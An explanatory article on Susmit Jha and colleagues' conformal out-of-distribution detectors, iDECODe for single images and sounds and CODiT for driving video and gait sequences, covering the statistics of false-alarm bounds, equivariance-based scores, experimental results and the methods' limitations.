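# Susmit Jha's conformal and equivariance-based out-of-distribution detection

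## The problem and what a conformal test guarantees

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a model that classifies animal photographs may be given a photograph of a truck, or a car's vision system trained only on fair-weather images may be used in heavy rain. Susmit Jha, a computer scientist who worked at the research institute SRI International until 2025, has built several OOD detectors with Ramneet Kaur, Anirban Roy, Oleg Sokolsky, Insup Lee and others. Two of them, iDECODe and CODiT, measure how unusual a model's response to transformed inputs is and combine this measure with a test from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that ranks new data against old. The test limits how often the detector flags inputs that come from the training distribution.

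A classifier's confidence has no dependable meaning on inputs unlike its training data, which is where a warning is most needed. The last layer usually applies a formula called softmax, which turns raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read the largest number as the model's confidence. A network with only two classes, cat and dog, therefore splits all its confidence between them even when the picture shows a truck, and nothing in ordinary training pushes it to split evenly there. *Are all outliers alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from the known fact that deep networks make wrong predictions with very high confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Jha's slide deck from June 2022, *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, gives the example of a lane detector whose training data stop at a precipitation level of 25 and which fails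 in heavier rain. Softmax confidence does carry some information about unfamiliarity, and detectors that put a threshold on it are a common baseline.

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, want a detector to let the model abstain from predicting on OOD inputs in safety-critical settings such as autonomous vehicles and medicine. Something else then has to take over, and Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, had in mind a different controller or human supervision. Either handover is disruptive when unnecessary, which is why it is useful to bound the rate of false alarms.

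Jha and Roy worked at SRI's Computer Science Laboratory in Menlo Park. Their collaborators at the University of Pennsylvania were Kaur, a graduate student, and the computer scientists Sokolsky and Lee. The group's 2021 paper came out of Kaur's summer internship at SRI. Sangdon Park and the statistician Edgar Dobriban joined for iDECODe, whose acknowledgments list grants from the Army Research Office, the Air Force Research Laboratory with the defense research agency DARPA, and the National Science Foundation. The National Science Foundation grant went to SRI for a project called "Self-Improving Cyber-Physical Systems", which ran from 2017 to 2020 according to the research portal CPS-VO. Jha also led a team in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, according to SRI, and joined DARPA as a program manager in August 2025, according to the agency's profile of him.

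Jha's published view of such detectors was unenthusiastic at first. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) called it "prudent" to check whether an input resembles the training data, but said that changing a few pixels often defeats these checks and that they "do not contribute greatly to assurance" (justified confidence that a system is fit for critical use). They preferred a system that maintains a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict what the sensors should report, and raises an alarm when the prediction errors are large.

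The 2022 slides allow unpredictable components in a safe system if a predictable monitor guards them. They present iDECODe as a source of guarantees that earlier self-supervised and unsupervised detectors lacked. They also raise the question of how the monitor differs from what it guards if it needs learned components too. A conformal test partly answers this, because its bound on false alarms holds however erratic the learned part is. Jha's May 2025 talk, *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, calls uncertainty quantification and semantic consistency "essential" to assurance and cites both iDECODe and CODiT. His *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI* places the two detectors in a larger architecture where each layer outputs a distribution over decisions, which makes disagreement between layers measurable. The 2020 complaint about undetected OOD inputs still applies,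 because a bound on false alarms does not limit missed detections.

### Inductive conformal anomaly detection

iDECODe is built on inductive conformal anomaly detection (ICAD), which Laxhammar and Falkman introduced in 2015. ICAD turns any rule for scoring how strange an input is into a test with a chosen false alarm rate.

1. Split the training data into a proper training set and a calibration set of k examples.
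2. Train the model on the proper training set alone, and fix a non-conformity score: a number that says how unlike the training data an input looks, with higher meaning stranger.
3. Score the k calibration examples and store the results.
4. Score the new input in the same way, and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
5. Compute the conformal p-value, p = (count + 1)/(k + 1).
6. Flag the input as OOD if p < ε, where ε is the highest false alarm rate the user will accept.

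With k = 99 and ε = 0.05, the detector flags a new input when it is among the four strangest (highest-scoring) of the hundred examples made up of the input and the calibration set. If three calibration examples score higher than the input, then p = (3 + 1)/100 = 0.04 and the detector flags it. If four score higher, p is exactly 0.05, which is not below the threshold, so the input passes.

The split saves computation, because the older, non-inductive version of the method recomputes every training example's score each time a new input arrives. It also keeps the comparison fair. A model is fitted to its training examples, so they tend to score as less strange than fresh data, and ranking against them would make ordinary new inputs look suspicious. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, restates the method with the condition that the score must be trained independently of the calibration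 data.

The threshold ε bounds the false alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm when the new input comes from the training distribution. In that case, the new score and the k calibration scores are k + 1 numbers produced in the same way. If no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. The p-value is that rank divided by k + 1, so it takes each of the values 1/(k + 1), 2/(k + 1), ..., 1 with probability 1/(k + 1). At most (k + 1)ε of these values lie below ε, so the chance of an alarm is at most ε. In the example it is exactly 4%, because four of the hundred ranks trigger an alarm. The argument does not depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the model.

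Kaur and colleagues prove this for iDECODe, assuming that ties have probability zero. The bound still holds with ties, because the count includes equal scores, which can only raise p and make an alarm less likely.

The "+1" in the formula counts the new input along with the k calibration examples. Cai and Koutsoukos define p without it, as the count divided by k. An input stranger than all 99 calibration examples then gets p = 0 and triggers an alarm at any threshold, even ε = 0.001, although one in-distribution input in a hundred will be that strange by chance. With the "+1", the smallest possible p is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 examples, so a detector set to a false alarm rate of 0.001 never raises an alarm. To detect anything at that rate, it needs a much larger calibration set.

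That 2020 paper brought ICAD to autonomous systems before iDECODe. Cai and Koutsoukos scored camera images with neural networks, one of which compresses and reconstructs each image so that the score reflects how accurate the reconstruction is. They tested the detectors in a driving simulator on an emergency braking system and a self-driving controller. In the braking tests, the OOD inputs were images with heavier rain, and the detector responded in under a second with very few false alarms. They accumulated evidence over a sequence of images because they expected that relying on single p-values would make the detector oversensitive.

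### What the bound leaves out

The proof requires the new input and the calibration examples to be exchangeable when the input is familiar, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Examples drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.) meet this condition, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card dealt changes what remains. Consecutive video frames are generally not exchangeable, because neighboring frames resemble each other. *CODiT* (Kaur, 2022) deals with sequence data of this kind.

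When the condition fails, ε no longer bounds anything. Suppose a company collects its calibration images in summer and runs the detector in winter. The alarm rate in winter could be 5% or 60%. One could reply that winter images are OOD and deserve the alarms, and formally that is right. But an operator who thinks of winter driving as normal will experience them as false ones. Cai and Koutsoukos accordingly list three readings of an alarm: the input is OOD, or it is a rare example from the training distribution, or the training examples were not independent and identically distributed in the first place. (Nor is an unfamiliar input necessarily dangerous, an objection behind the safety monitor of 2025.)

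The bound does not cover missed OOD inputs, which is a more serious limitation for anyone relying on the method for safety. A detector that ignores the image and assigns a random score still has symmetric ranks and a false alarm rate of at most ε, but on average it catches at most a fraction ε of OOD inputs. The guarantee holds for every score, so the ability to detect OOD inputs depends on the score, and only experiments can measure that ability.

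The bound limits the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, which the iDECODe paper calls the "false detection rate", or FDR. This is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, the usual meaning of FDR in statistics, which concerns the share of alarms that are false. The two can differ greatly. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the detector catches all 10. At a false alarm rate of 4%, it also flags about 400 of the 9,990 familiar inputs, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

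The probability of flagging a familiar input is at most ε when averaged over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, but a deployed detector has just one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) work out the consequences in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. In the example, the detector flags any input that scores above the fourth-highest calibration score. If that score happens to be low, the detector will flag too many familiar inputs for as long as the calibration set stays in use.

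For independent data without ties, the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. For the rule that raises an alarm when p ≤ α, Bates and colleagues give the parameters as ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration examples and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. ICAD's stricter rule, p < 0.05, is equivalent to p ≤ 0.04 with 99 examples, so ℓ is 4. The distribution is then Beta(4, 96), with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of about 2%. Roughly a quarter of calibration sets have a true false alarm rate above the nominal 5%, and about one in 26 have a rate above 8%.

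More calibration data reduce the spread. With 999 examples, the mean is 4.9% and the standard deviation is about 0.7%. But the relative spread falls only with the square root of the product of the calibration set's size and the threshold, so the true rate is still hard to control at strict thresholds. Bates and colleagues note that at a nominal 1%, the true rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 examples. They suggest inflating the p-values until the bound holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets, which reduces sensitivity somewhat. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

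Even a good calibration set does not ensure that false alarms are spread evenly across normal inputs. If 3% of a car's normal driving takes place at night, a detector could flag every night image and still stay within a 5% limit on false alarms. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, describe the same limitation for conformal prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Guaranteeing that chance for each particular input would require stronger assumptions about the distribution or infinite data.

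Finally, the bound applies to one input at a time. At a false alarm rate of 4%, a detector that checks ten familiar images a second raises 24 false alarms a minute on average. A natural response is to pool the evidence from several inputs, but p-values that share a calibration set are slightly correlated, and the effect of this correlation grows with the number of inputs. Fisher's method, a classical way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that, with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, its nominal 5% false alarm rate for the whole batch becomes 20.5%.

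### Equivariance and the measures of success

The conformal test works with any score, so the detector's usefulness depends on the score chosen. Jha, Kaur and their coauthors base theirs on equivariance, the property that transforming a model's input changes its output in a known way. For example, if a model draws a box around a cat in a photograph, shifting the photograph ten pixels to the right should shift the box the same way. In symbols, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), which means that applying the transformation g to the image x and then running the model f gives the same result as running the model first and then applying a matching transformation g′ to its output. Invariance is the case where the output does not change. A classifier that labels an upright cat "cat" should give the same label when the picture is turned on its side.

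Some network designs guarantee equivariance to certain transformations for every input. More often, a model learns equivariance from transformed copies of its training data, and the property then holds more reliably for inputs like that data than for others. Kaur and colleagues call this the crucial insight behind iDECODe, whose score measures how far a model departs from the expected equivariance.

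The experiments repeatedly use two measures of how well a score separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random in-distribution one. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. Converting scores to p-values preserves their order apart from ties, so the conformal step barely changes AUROC while adding a bound on false alarms.

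AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would tolerate. The other measure, the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, uses a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs the detector catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of in-distribution inputs. The papers call this "TNR at 90% TPR" (true negative rate at 90% true positive rate) because they count in-distribution inputs as positives. A detector that scores 60% misses 40% of OOD inputs at that threshold.

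## iDECODe: testing single images and sounds

iDECODe's non-conformity score is the size of a model's departure from equivariance, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network has learned from animal photographs to tell how far a picture has been rotated. On a new animal photograph, the legs and the ground give the angle away, so the network's guess is close. On a picture of a tiled floor it has little to go on and will often be far off, and a large error suggests that the picture is unfamiliar.

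### The score

For an input x and a transformation g, Kaur and colleagues define the score as

L[M(g(x)), g′M(x)]

where M is the model, g′ is the change that g should cause in its output, and L is a loss function that measures how far the actual output is from the expected one.

One version of the score suits an ordinary classifier trained on transformed copies of its data. Its prediction should be the same before and after a transformation g, so g′ changes nothing and the score is ‖M(g(x)) − M(x)‖², the squared difference between the two sets of class probabilities. If rotating a familiar photograph changes the probabilities for cat and dog from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.90 and 0.10, the score is 0.005. If rotating an unfamiliar one changes them from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.72.

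The other version uses a model trained to predict which transformation g was applied to the input x. The expected output is g, so the score is L[M(g(x)), g]. L can be the squared error if the transformation is described by numbers, such as a shift and a scale. If the transformation is one of a few rotations, L can be the cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns the true rotation a low probability.

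KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, did relatively poorly as a loss on softmax outputs. *iDECODe* explains that a network may spread its probabilities almost evenly over the classes for an OOD input, both before and after the transformation, so the divergence is small even though the network has learned nothing about such inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the squared difference is also near zero in that case. KL's poor result also doesn't rule out divergences in general. *TriScore* (2026) compares class probabilities under flips and crops with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, and adds two signals of other kinds.

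### One p-value from several transformations

A single transformation gives a noisy score, since the model may guess the rotation of a strange image correctly by luck. It is less likely to do so five times in a row. iDECODe therefore works as follows:

1. For each calibration example, draw n transformations at random from a fixed distribution, compute the n scores and store their sum.
2. For a new input, draw n fresh transformations from the same distribution and sum the scores in the same way.
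3. Compare the new sum with the stored ones using ICAD.

iDECODe adds the scores before the ranking, so each input has only one p-value and needs no merging function, a rule that combines several p-values into one.

The bound on false alarms still holds with random transformations, even though two images no longer undergo the same test, because one can treat the transformations as part of the input. Each familiar image and its n transformations form a bundle (x, g₁, ..., gₙ). The new bundle and the calibration bundles are independent draws from one distribution, and the same function turns each bundle into a sum. The sums are therefore also independent and identically distributed, so the ranking argument for ICAD applies unchanged.

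The proof in the paper's appendix includes this observation, but also the claim that the scores are still identically distributed after conditioning on the transformations actually drawn. That claim is false in general. Suppose the model predicts quarter turns less accurately than small ones, and the new image gets five quarter turns while the calibration images get a mixture. Given those draws, the new image's sum will tend to be high, and the chance of a false alarm can exceed ε. Other draws make a false alarm less likely, and the average over draws stays within ε. The theorem is correct without the conditioning step, but its bound applies to the average over random transformations as well as over calibration sets. Applying one fixed set of transformations to every image would avoid the mismatch, because the scores would then be identically distributed.

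In the authors' tests with 1,000 calibration images and thresholds from 5% to 50%, the measured false alarm rate stayed below ε on average.

### The 2022 experiments

Most of the image tests used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Given an original image and a transformed version, the network predicted the scaling, rotation and corner shifts that linked them. Of the 50,000 training images, 45,000 were used to train the network and 5,000 were held out for calibration. The OOD images came from SVHN (house numbers), LSUN and Places365 (scenes), ImageNet (objects) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred other classes). The baseline was softmax confidence.

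| OOD dataset | AUROC, 1 transformation | AUROC, 5 transformations | AUROC, softmax | Caught at 10% false alarms, 5 transformations | Caught at 10% false alarms, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.86 | 95.70 | 87.86 | 93.8% | 55.7% |
| LSUN | 79.47 | 85.98 | 89.90 | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet | 82.21 | 87.97 | 87.32 | 70.3% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.60 | 78.04 | 83.13 | 48.7% | 50.5% |
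| Places365 | 96.87 | 99.98 | 83.48 | almost 100% | 52.8% |

Using five transformations instead of one improved detection on every dataset. But at a 10% false alarm rate, the detector still missed more than half of the CIFAR-100 images, which does not violate the guarantee. When trained on house numbers instead, the detector caught only about 41% of CIFAR-10 images, although animals and vehicles look nothing like house numbers.

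As expected, the conformal step made almost no difference to AUROC. The raw score from one transformation had an AUROC of 92.86 on SVHN and 72.61 on CIFAR-100.

Softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than iDECODe on LSUN and CIFAR-100, even when iDECODe used 20 transformations (87.94 and 79.92). Softmax confidence may also have been at a disadvantage, because its classifier was built on the frozen transformation-predicting network and reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kaur and colleagues' 2021 paper on the diversity of outliers had reported a softmax AUROC of 92.8 on LSUN with an ordinary classifier.

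In one-class tests, the network trains on a single class and should flag all the others. iDECODe averaged 91.19 on CIFAR-10, slightly ahead of the best earlier method at 90.1. On CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 superclasses, it averaged 80.66 against 89.6 for CSI, which trains a network to distinguish images from strongly altered copies of them. Kaur and colleagues argue that CSI uses these copies as OOD data during training, whereas iDECODe needs no OOD data, and that CSI offers no detection guarantee as far as they know. These arguments do little to offset a gap of about nine points, because CSI makes the copies from its training images and so needs no outside data, and anyone could calibrate its score with ICAD to get the same bound.

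The audio results are weak. The authors sorted 20 kinds of sound into four sets of five and trained a classifier on each set, using transformations that masked stretches of time or bands of frequency. With 20 transformations, iDECODe's mean AUROC was 60.09, compared with 55.32 for softmax confidence and 50 for random guessing. Each detector had only 75 calibration sounds, so it could not flag any sound at a threshold of 1%.

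On adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, iDECODe's AUROC was between 95 and 97 for four kinds of attack on two classifiers. A supervised detector based on the Mahalanobis distance (explained below) was nearly perfect on the attack it had trained on, but on another attack, DeepFool, it scored only 78 and 83 for the two classifiers, while iDECODe scored 96 and 95. However, the attacks targeted only the classifiers, and iDECODe ran on a separate network. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for alterations that also keep its score low. The results therefore don't show that iDECODe overcomes the problem Jha complained about in 2020, that changing a few pixels often defeats such checks.

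### Why one score is not enough

The most useful finding for later work is in the appendix, where iDECODe replaces the scalings, rotations and shifts with rotations alone. With five transformations, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rises from 78.04 to 83.08, level with softmax confidence, and it also rises slightly on LSUN and ImageNet. But it falls from 99.98 to 88.15 on Places365 and from 95.70 to 92.37 on SVHN. The loss function also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transformations. Still, an operator would have to choose between the two versions without knowing which kind of OOD input to expect.

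Kaur and colleagues suggest that OOD datasets may be unfamiliar in different ways, and leave this for future work. They had made the general case in *Are all outliers alike?*, which sorts OOD inputs by the kind of uncertainty involved. An input may lie far from all the training data (epistemic uncertainty), near the data as a whole but far from the class that the model predicts, or between two classes (aleatoric uncertainty). The paper also distinguishes large deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot from small deviations in directions where they hardly vary.

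To show that existing detectors have blind spots, they trained a classifier on points forming two crescents and added a cluster of OOD points for each of these three positions. The detectors ran at a 5% false alarm rate:

- The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the training average relative to their normal variation, caught 39% of the OOD points. It found only the cluster far from all the data.
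- Softmax confidence caught 61% and missed that same cluster.
- A test of how well each class's main directions of variation reconstruct the input caught 81% and missed the points between the classes.
- Disagreement among the labels of the nearest training examples caught 15%, all of them between the classes.

All four together caught 99.6%. The authors placed the clusters themselves, so the demonstration shows that blind spots exist but not how often they matter in practice.

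Their detector for real images is a weighted sum of four such measures. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and a ResNet50 network, it detected 85.9% of SVHN images at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 72.9% for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. With SVHN as the training data, the Mahalanobis detector was slightly better. The sum has no false alarm guarantee, and its weights are trained on adversarial images as a stand-in for real OOD data.

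### Combining detectors with a guarantee

Jha and Roy took up the problem again with two researchers at the University of Illinois. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to adding up scores because they can cancel. If an OOD input raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, the sum doesn't move. They compute a separate conformal p-value for each of K scores, using one calibration set, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The detector flags the input if, for any i from 1 to K, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

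iε / (CK), where C = (1 + s)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K)

The sum of fractions in C allows for any dependence between the scores, which must depend on each other because they all come from one image. The number s is a margin for an unlucky calibration set. With 11 scores, ε = 0.1 and s = 1, one p-value below about 0.0015 is enough to raise an alarm, and so are eleven p-values below about 0.0166.

Magesh and colleagues call iDECODe's guarantee "not strong" because it only holds on average over calibration sets. Theirs says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set in use keeps the false alarm rate at or below ε. The price is more calibration data. In their experiments they used up to 11 scores and 5,000 calibration images. With 11 scores, ε = 0.1 and s = 1, the condition in their theorem gives no assurance at all for a set of that size. With s = 2 it gives about 90%, at thresholds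 a third lower. The condition is cautious, though, and the measured false alarm rates stayed within the limit. (The calibration images came from the classifiers' usual training data, so the pre-trained networks may have seen them before, which would make them look too ordinary.)

The scores were Mahalanobis distances at several layers of the network, Gram scores (based on whether correlations between features fall outside the range seen in training) and an energy score computed from the classifier's output. Mahalanobis and Gram scores from the fourth layer of one network were better at detecting house numbers than scenes, while those from its fifth layer were better at detecting scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and a 10% false alarm rate, the combination detected 97.0–98.0% of OOD images across four datasets on a ResNet34 network. The Mahalanobis distance at the next-to-last layer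 detected 83–91%, the summed Gram scores 92–96% and the energy score 73–81%. A majority vote among the same 11 scores detected 81–91%.

At the same false alarm rate, iDECODe with five transformations detected 64% of LSUN images and the combination detected 98%. The networks differed and the images may have been prepared differently, but the gap is large. Magesh and colleagues did not test CIFAR-100, the hardest dataset for iDECODe. Their procedure can use any score, so iDECODe's could be one of the K scores. A journal version, *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, followed in 2023.

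### Image detection and conformal testing in 2025–2026

Researchers now mostly test image detectors on classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, and report results separately for "near" OOD images, which resemble those classes, and "far" ones. Near images remain hard to detect. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), softmax confidence on a ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 76.0 on near images and 85.2 on far ones. Adding a new signal raises these figures to 79.3 and 89.6, but the detector still misses 63% of near images at a 5% false alarm rate.

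Some of the reported errors come from the test data. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), cleaning 11 older OOD datasets cut the average share of missed images from 22.6% to 12.2%. But on the paper's own benchmark, even the best pairing of a network with one of 21 detectors missed 64.4% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate.

No single detector has proved best across all datasets, roughly as one would expect from the 2021 paper. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares detectors across 17 domains. The Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average error but failed on ImageNet, and the method with the best worst-case performance did badly on CIFAR-100. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that which of 22 scores works best depends on the geometry of a network's features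 and on how far the OOD images are from the training data. They used that geometry to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network, without any OOD data. The predictions transferred between two related convolutional networks, but on 47 ImageNet models a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

Researchers still use equivariance to detect OOD inputs. *GEPC* (2026) scores images by how far a pre-trained diffusion model, a type of image generator, departs from equivariance when they are transformed. The method needs no further training and can mark where in the image equivariance fails. Instead of iDECODe's conformal test, it offers theoretical bounds on the score for familiar and OOD inputs, under assumptions about the diffusion model's accuracy.

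*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes ready-made software for ICAD. Newer research addresses problems that ICAD's bound doesn't rule out, such as false alarms that fall mostly on one kind of familiar input. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) studied this problem in systems that draw a box around each object in an image. With one reference set for all boxes and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, ranged from 0% to 37% depending on the box's size and whether it touched the edge of the image. They then ranked each box only against familiar boxes with the same size level and edge contact, and removed the remaining effect of size. This narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8%. On PASCAL-VOC, another dataset, the same changes raised AUROC from 74 to 93,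 because large and small boxes no longer shared one threshold. The guarantee still requires exchangeable reference boxes, but theirs came from images the detector had trained on.

A related problem is an input that is unusual only in its context, for which *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops p-values.

Other work limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Ma, Zou and Liu's *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* does this for decisions made one after another. Sun, Sun and Zhao's *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) does it for large batches, using information such as time or location to flag inputs more readily where outliers cluster. Treating inputs unequally breaks the usual exchangeability condition, so the method pairs each test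 input with a held-out familiar one and requires only that the two be interchangeable when the test input is also familiar.

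## CODiT: testing driving video and sensor sequences

A video clip can be unfamiliar even if every frame in it looks normal. A single frame of a skidding car shows only a car at an angle to the road, as in an ordinary turn, and it takes several frames to see that the car is sliding. When a camera gets stuck and keeps sending the same picture, that picture may be a normal view of the road. Kaur and colleagues call such clips temporal OOD inputs, meaning windows of data that would look familiar if one ignored their order in time. Rain and fog don't count as temporal because they show in single frames.

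CODiT, which appeared in 2022 and in a conference version in 2023, tests windows of consecutive frames, each 16 frames long in the driving experiments. A detector that examines one image at a time, as iDECODe does, is unlikely to detect a skid or a stuck camera.

### Guessing what happened to the clip

CODiT applies iDECODe's idea to time. Its network learns from windows of normal driving, each of which undergoes one of five changes:

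- double speed, which skips every second frame
- shuffle, which puts the frames in random order
- reverse, which plays the clip backwards
- "periodic", which plays only the second half backwards
- no change

The network predicts which change took place. It is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses its input into a few features, and its filters span several frames at once. The non-conformity score is the cross-entropy of the prediction. The score is 0.11 if the network gives the true change a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if the probability is 0.2.

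A clip from a stuck camera must score badly on average. Its frames are identical, so it looks the same after each of the five changes, and the network gives the same answer every time. Whatever probabilities the network assigns, its average score over the five changes is therefore at least ln 5, or about 1.61, the score of a pure guess. There is no such argument for a skid, but Jha and his coauthors expected a network that had seen only normal driving to do worse on skidding cars. On real videos, its errors were much higher for all five changes.

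As with iDECODe, a single draw can mislead, so CODiT draws several changes for each window.

### From n p-values to one

1. Pick one window at random from each recorded calibration drive, apply a randomly drawn change and store the score.
2. Repeat this n times, which gives n calibration sets.
3. For a new window, draw n changes at random and compute the n scores.
4. Rank the first score against the first calibration set, the second against the second, and so on. This gives n conformal p-values.
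5. Combine them into one value F with Fisher's method, and flag the window if F < ε.

Taking only one window per drive avoids using neighboring windows, which resemble each other. Windows from separate drives can reasonably be treated as independent.

Fisher's method starts from the product of the p-values, t = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ. This product isn't itself a p-value, because it shrinks as n grows even when nothing is unusual. The method corrects for this:

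F = t × (1 + L + L²/2! + ... + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!), where L = −ln t

F is the probability that n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product of t or less. Combined this way, several mildly low p-values can add up to strong evidence. Two p-values of 0.1 give F = 0.056, three give 0.032 and five give 0.011, so three are enough to raise an alarm at ε = 0.05.

Computing one score took about 0.003 seconds. With n = 20, a window takes about 0.06 seconds, fast enough for ten windows a second.

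### Weather, skids and walking patterns

The largest comparison used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Kaur and colleagues recorded 33 drives in clear daytime weather, trained the network on 20 of them and kept 13 for calibration. Another 27 clear drives served as familiar test data. Image-editing software added rain, fog, snow or darkness to copies of these 27, and the effect grew stronger over each drive. CODiT used n = 20.

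The other detectors were Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE, a β-VAE, and one based on optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE scores single frames by how well it can reconstruct them, then combines the p-values in a running product that grows when many of them are small. The β-VAE is a variant of the VAE whose compressed features are easier to tell apart.

| Condition | AUROC, CODiT | AUROC, β-VAE | AUROC, optical flow | AUROC, VAE | Caught, CODiT | Caught, β-VAE |
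|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 99.71 | 92.07 | 84.21 | 53.56 | 98.6% | 81.0% |
| Fog | 99.66 | 41.02 | 86.09 | 52.02 | 98.1% | 2.8% |
| Snow | 96.67 | 97.52 | 95.91 | 53.23 | 86.5% | 99.7% |
| Night | 98.94 | 95.57 | 75.07 | 50.86 | 94.6% | 71.9% |

Kaur and colleagues report these detection rates at a false alarm rate of 10% in their table but 5% in their text. CODiT also raised alarms quickly, needing 1.4 windows on average after night began to fall and fewer for the other conditions. The optical-flow detector needed 85 windows at night.

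These results are strong, but a frame-by-frame detector could in principle catch the same conditions, as the β-VAE did with snow. The baselines may also be weaker here than elsewhere. Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, tested Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE on heavy rain generated by the simulator and reported an AUROC of 89.08. In the CODiT comparison, where the rain was added with editing software, the VAE's AUROC was close to chance.

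Temporal OOD inputs are the most important test of CODiT. To imitate a stuck camera, Jha and his colleagues chose a random moment in each of the 27 clear drives and replaced every later frame with the frame from that moment. Both frame-by-frame detectors did poorly on these replays, and CODiT did better than the optical-flow detector. It also did better on real videos of skidding cars. That experiment used 24 normal drives for training, 14 for calibration, and another 34 plus 100 skids for testing.

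On the skid videos, AUROC also depended on the choice of changes. With n = 5, it was between 84.78 and 87.67 for three sets of three changes, between 88.08 and 89.56 for sets of four, and 90.78 for all five. It also rose with n. Adding changes helped throughout, whereas swapping transformations in iDECODe helped on some datasets and hurt on others, but the CODiT result comes from only one dataset.

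Optical flow needs video, but CODiT was meant to work on other sensors too. The paper therefore also tests it on recordings of how people walk, from 16 healthy volunteers and 27 patients, nine each with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease. Illness shows more in the variation from stride to stride than in any single stride. For this test, the changes were frequency filters that keep fast or slow variation in some of the measurements, and n was 100.

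With windows of 16 time steps, CODiT's AUROC for all patients together was 83.85, against 76.23 for the paper's own baseline, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around normal data). CODiT did much better than the baseline on Huntington's disease (94.17 against 76.97) but worse on ALS (68.62 against 78.25). With windows of 18 steps, its ALS score rose to 79.61, slightly above the baseline. An 11-point change from two extra time steps suggests that the results are fragile, which is unsurprising because only five healthy people were left for testing after six were used for training and five for calibration.

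### Whether the false alarm bound holds

AUROC depends only on how F orders the windows, so the results above stand whether or not F is a valid p-value. Kaur and colleagues state as a theorem that the probability of a false alarm is at most ε, but this bound requires F to be a valid p-value.

The numbers from the CARLA setup look suspicious. With 13 calibration windows, no single p-value can fall below 1/14, or 0.071, so every alarm at ε = 0.05 comes from combining p-values. A window that outranks all 13 calibration windows in all 20 comparisons gets F ≈ 0.00000008. Yet each comparison uses windows from the same 13 drives, and a normal drive will be stranger than 13 others about one time in 14.

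Fisher's method requires independent p-values. The proof that CODiT's p-values are independent is based on the n changes and the n calibration sets being separate random draws. But all n scores come from the same test window, so if that window is a little odd, its p-values will tend to be low together.

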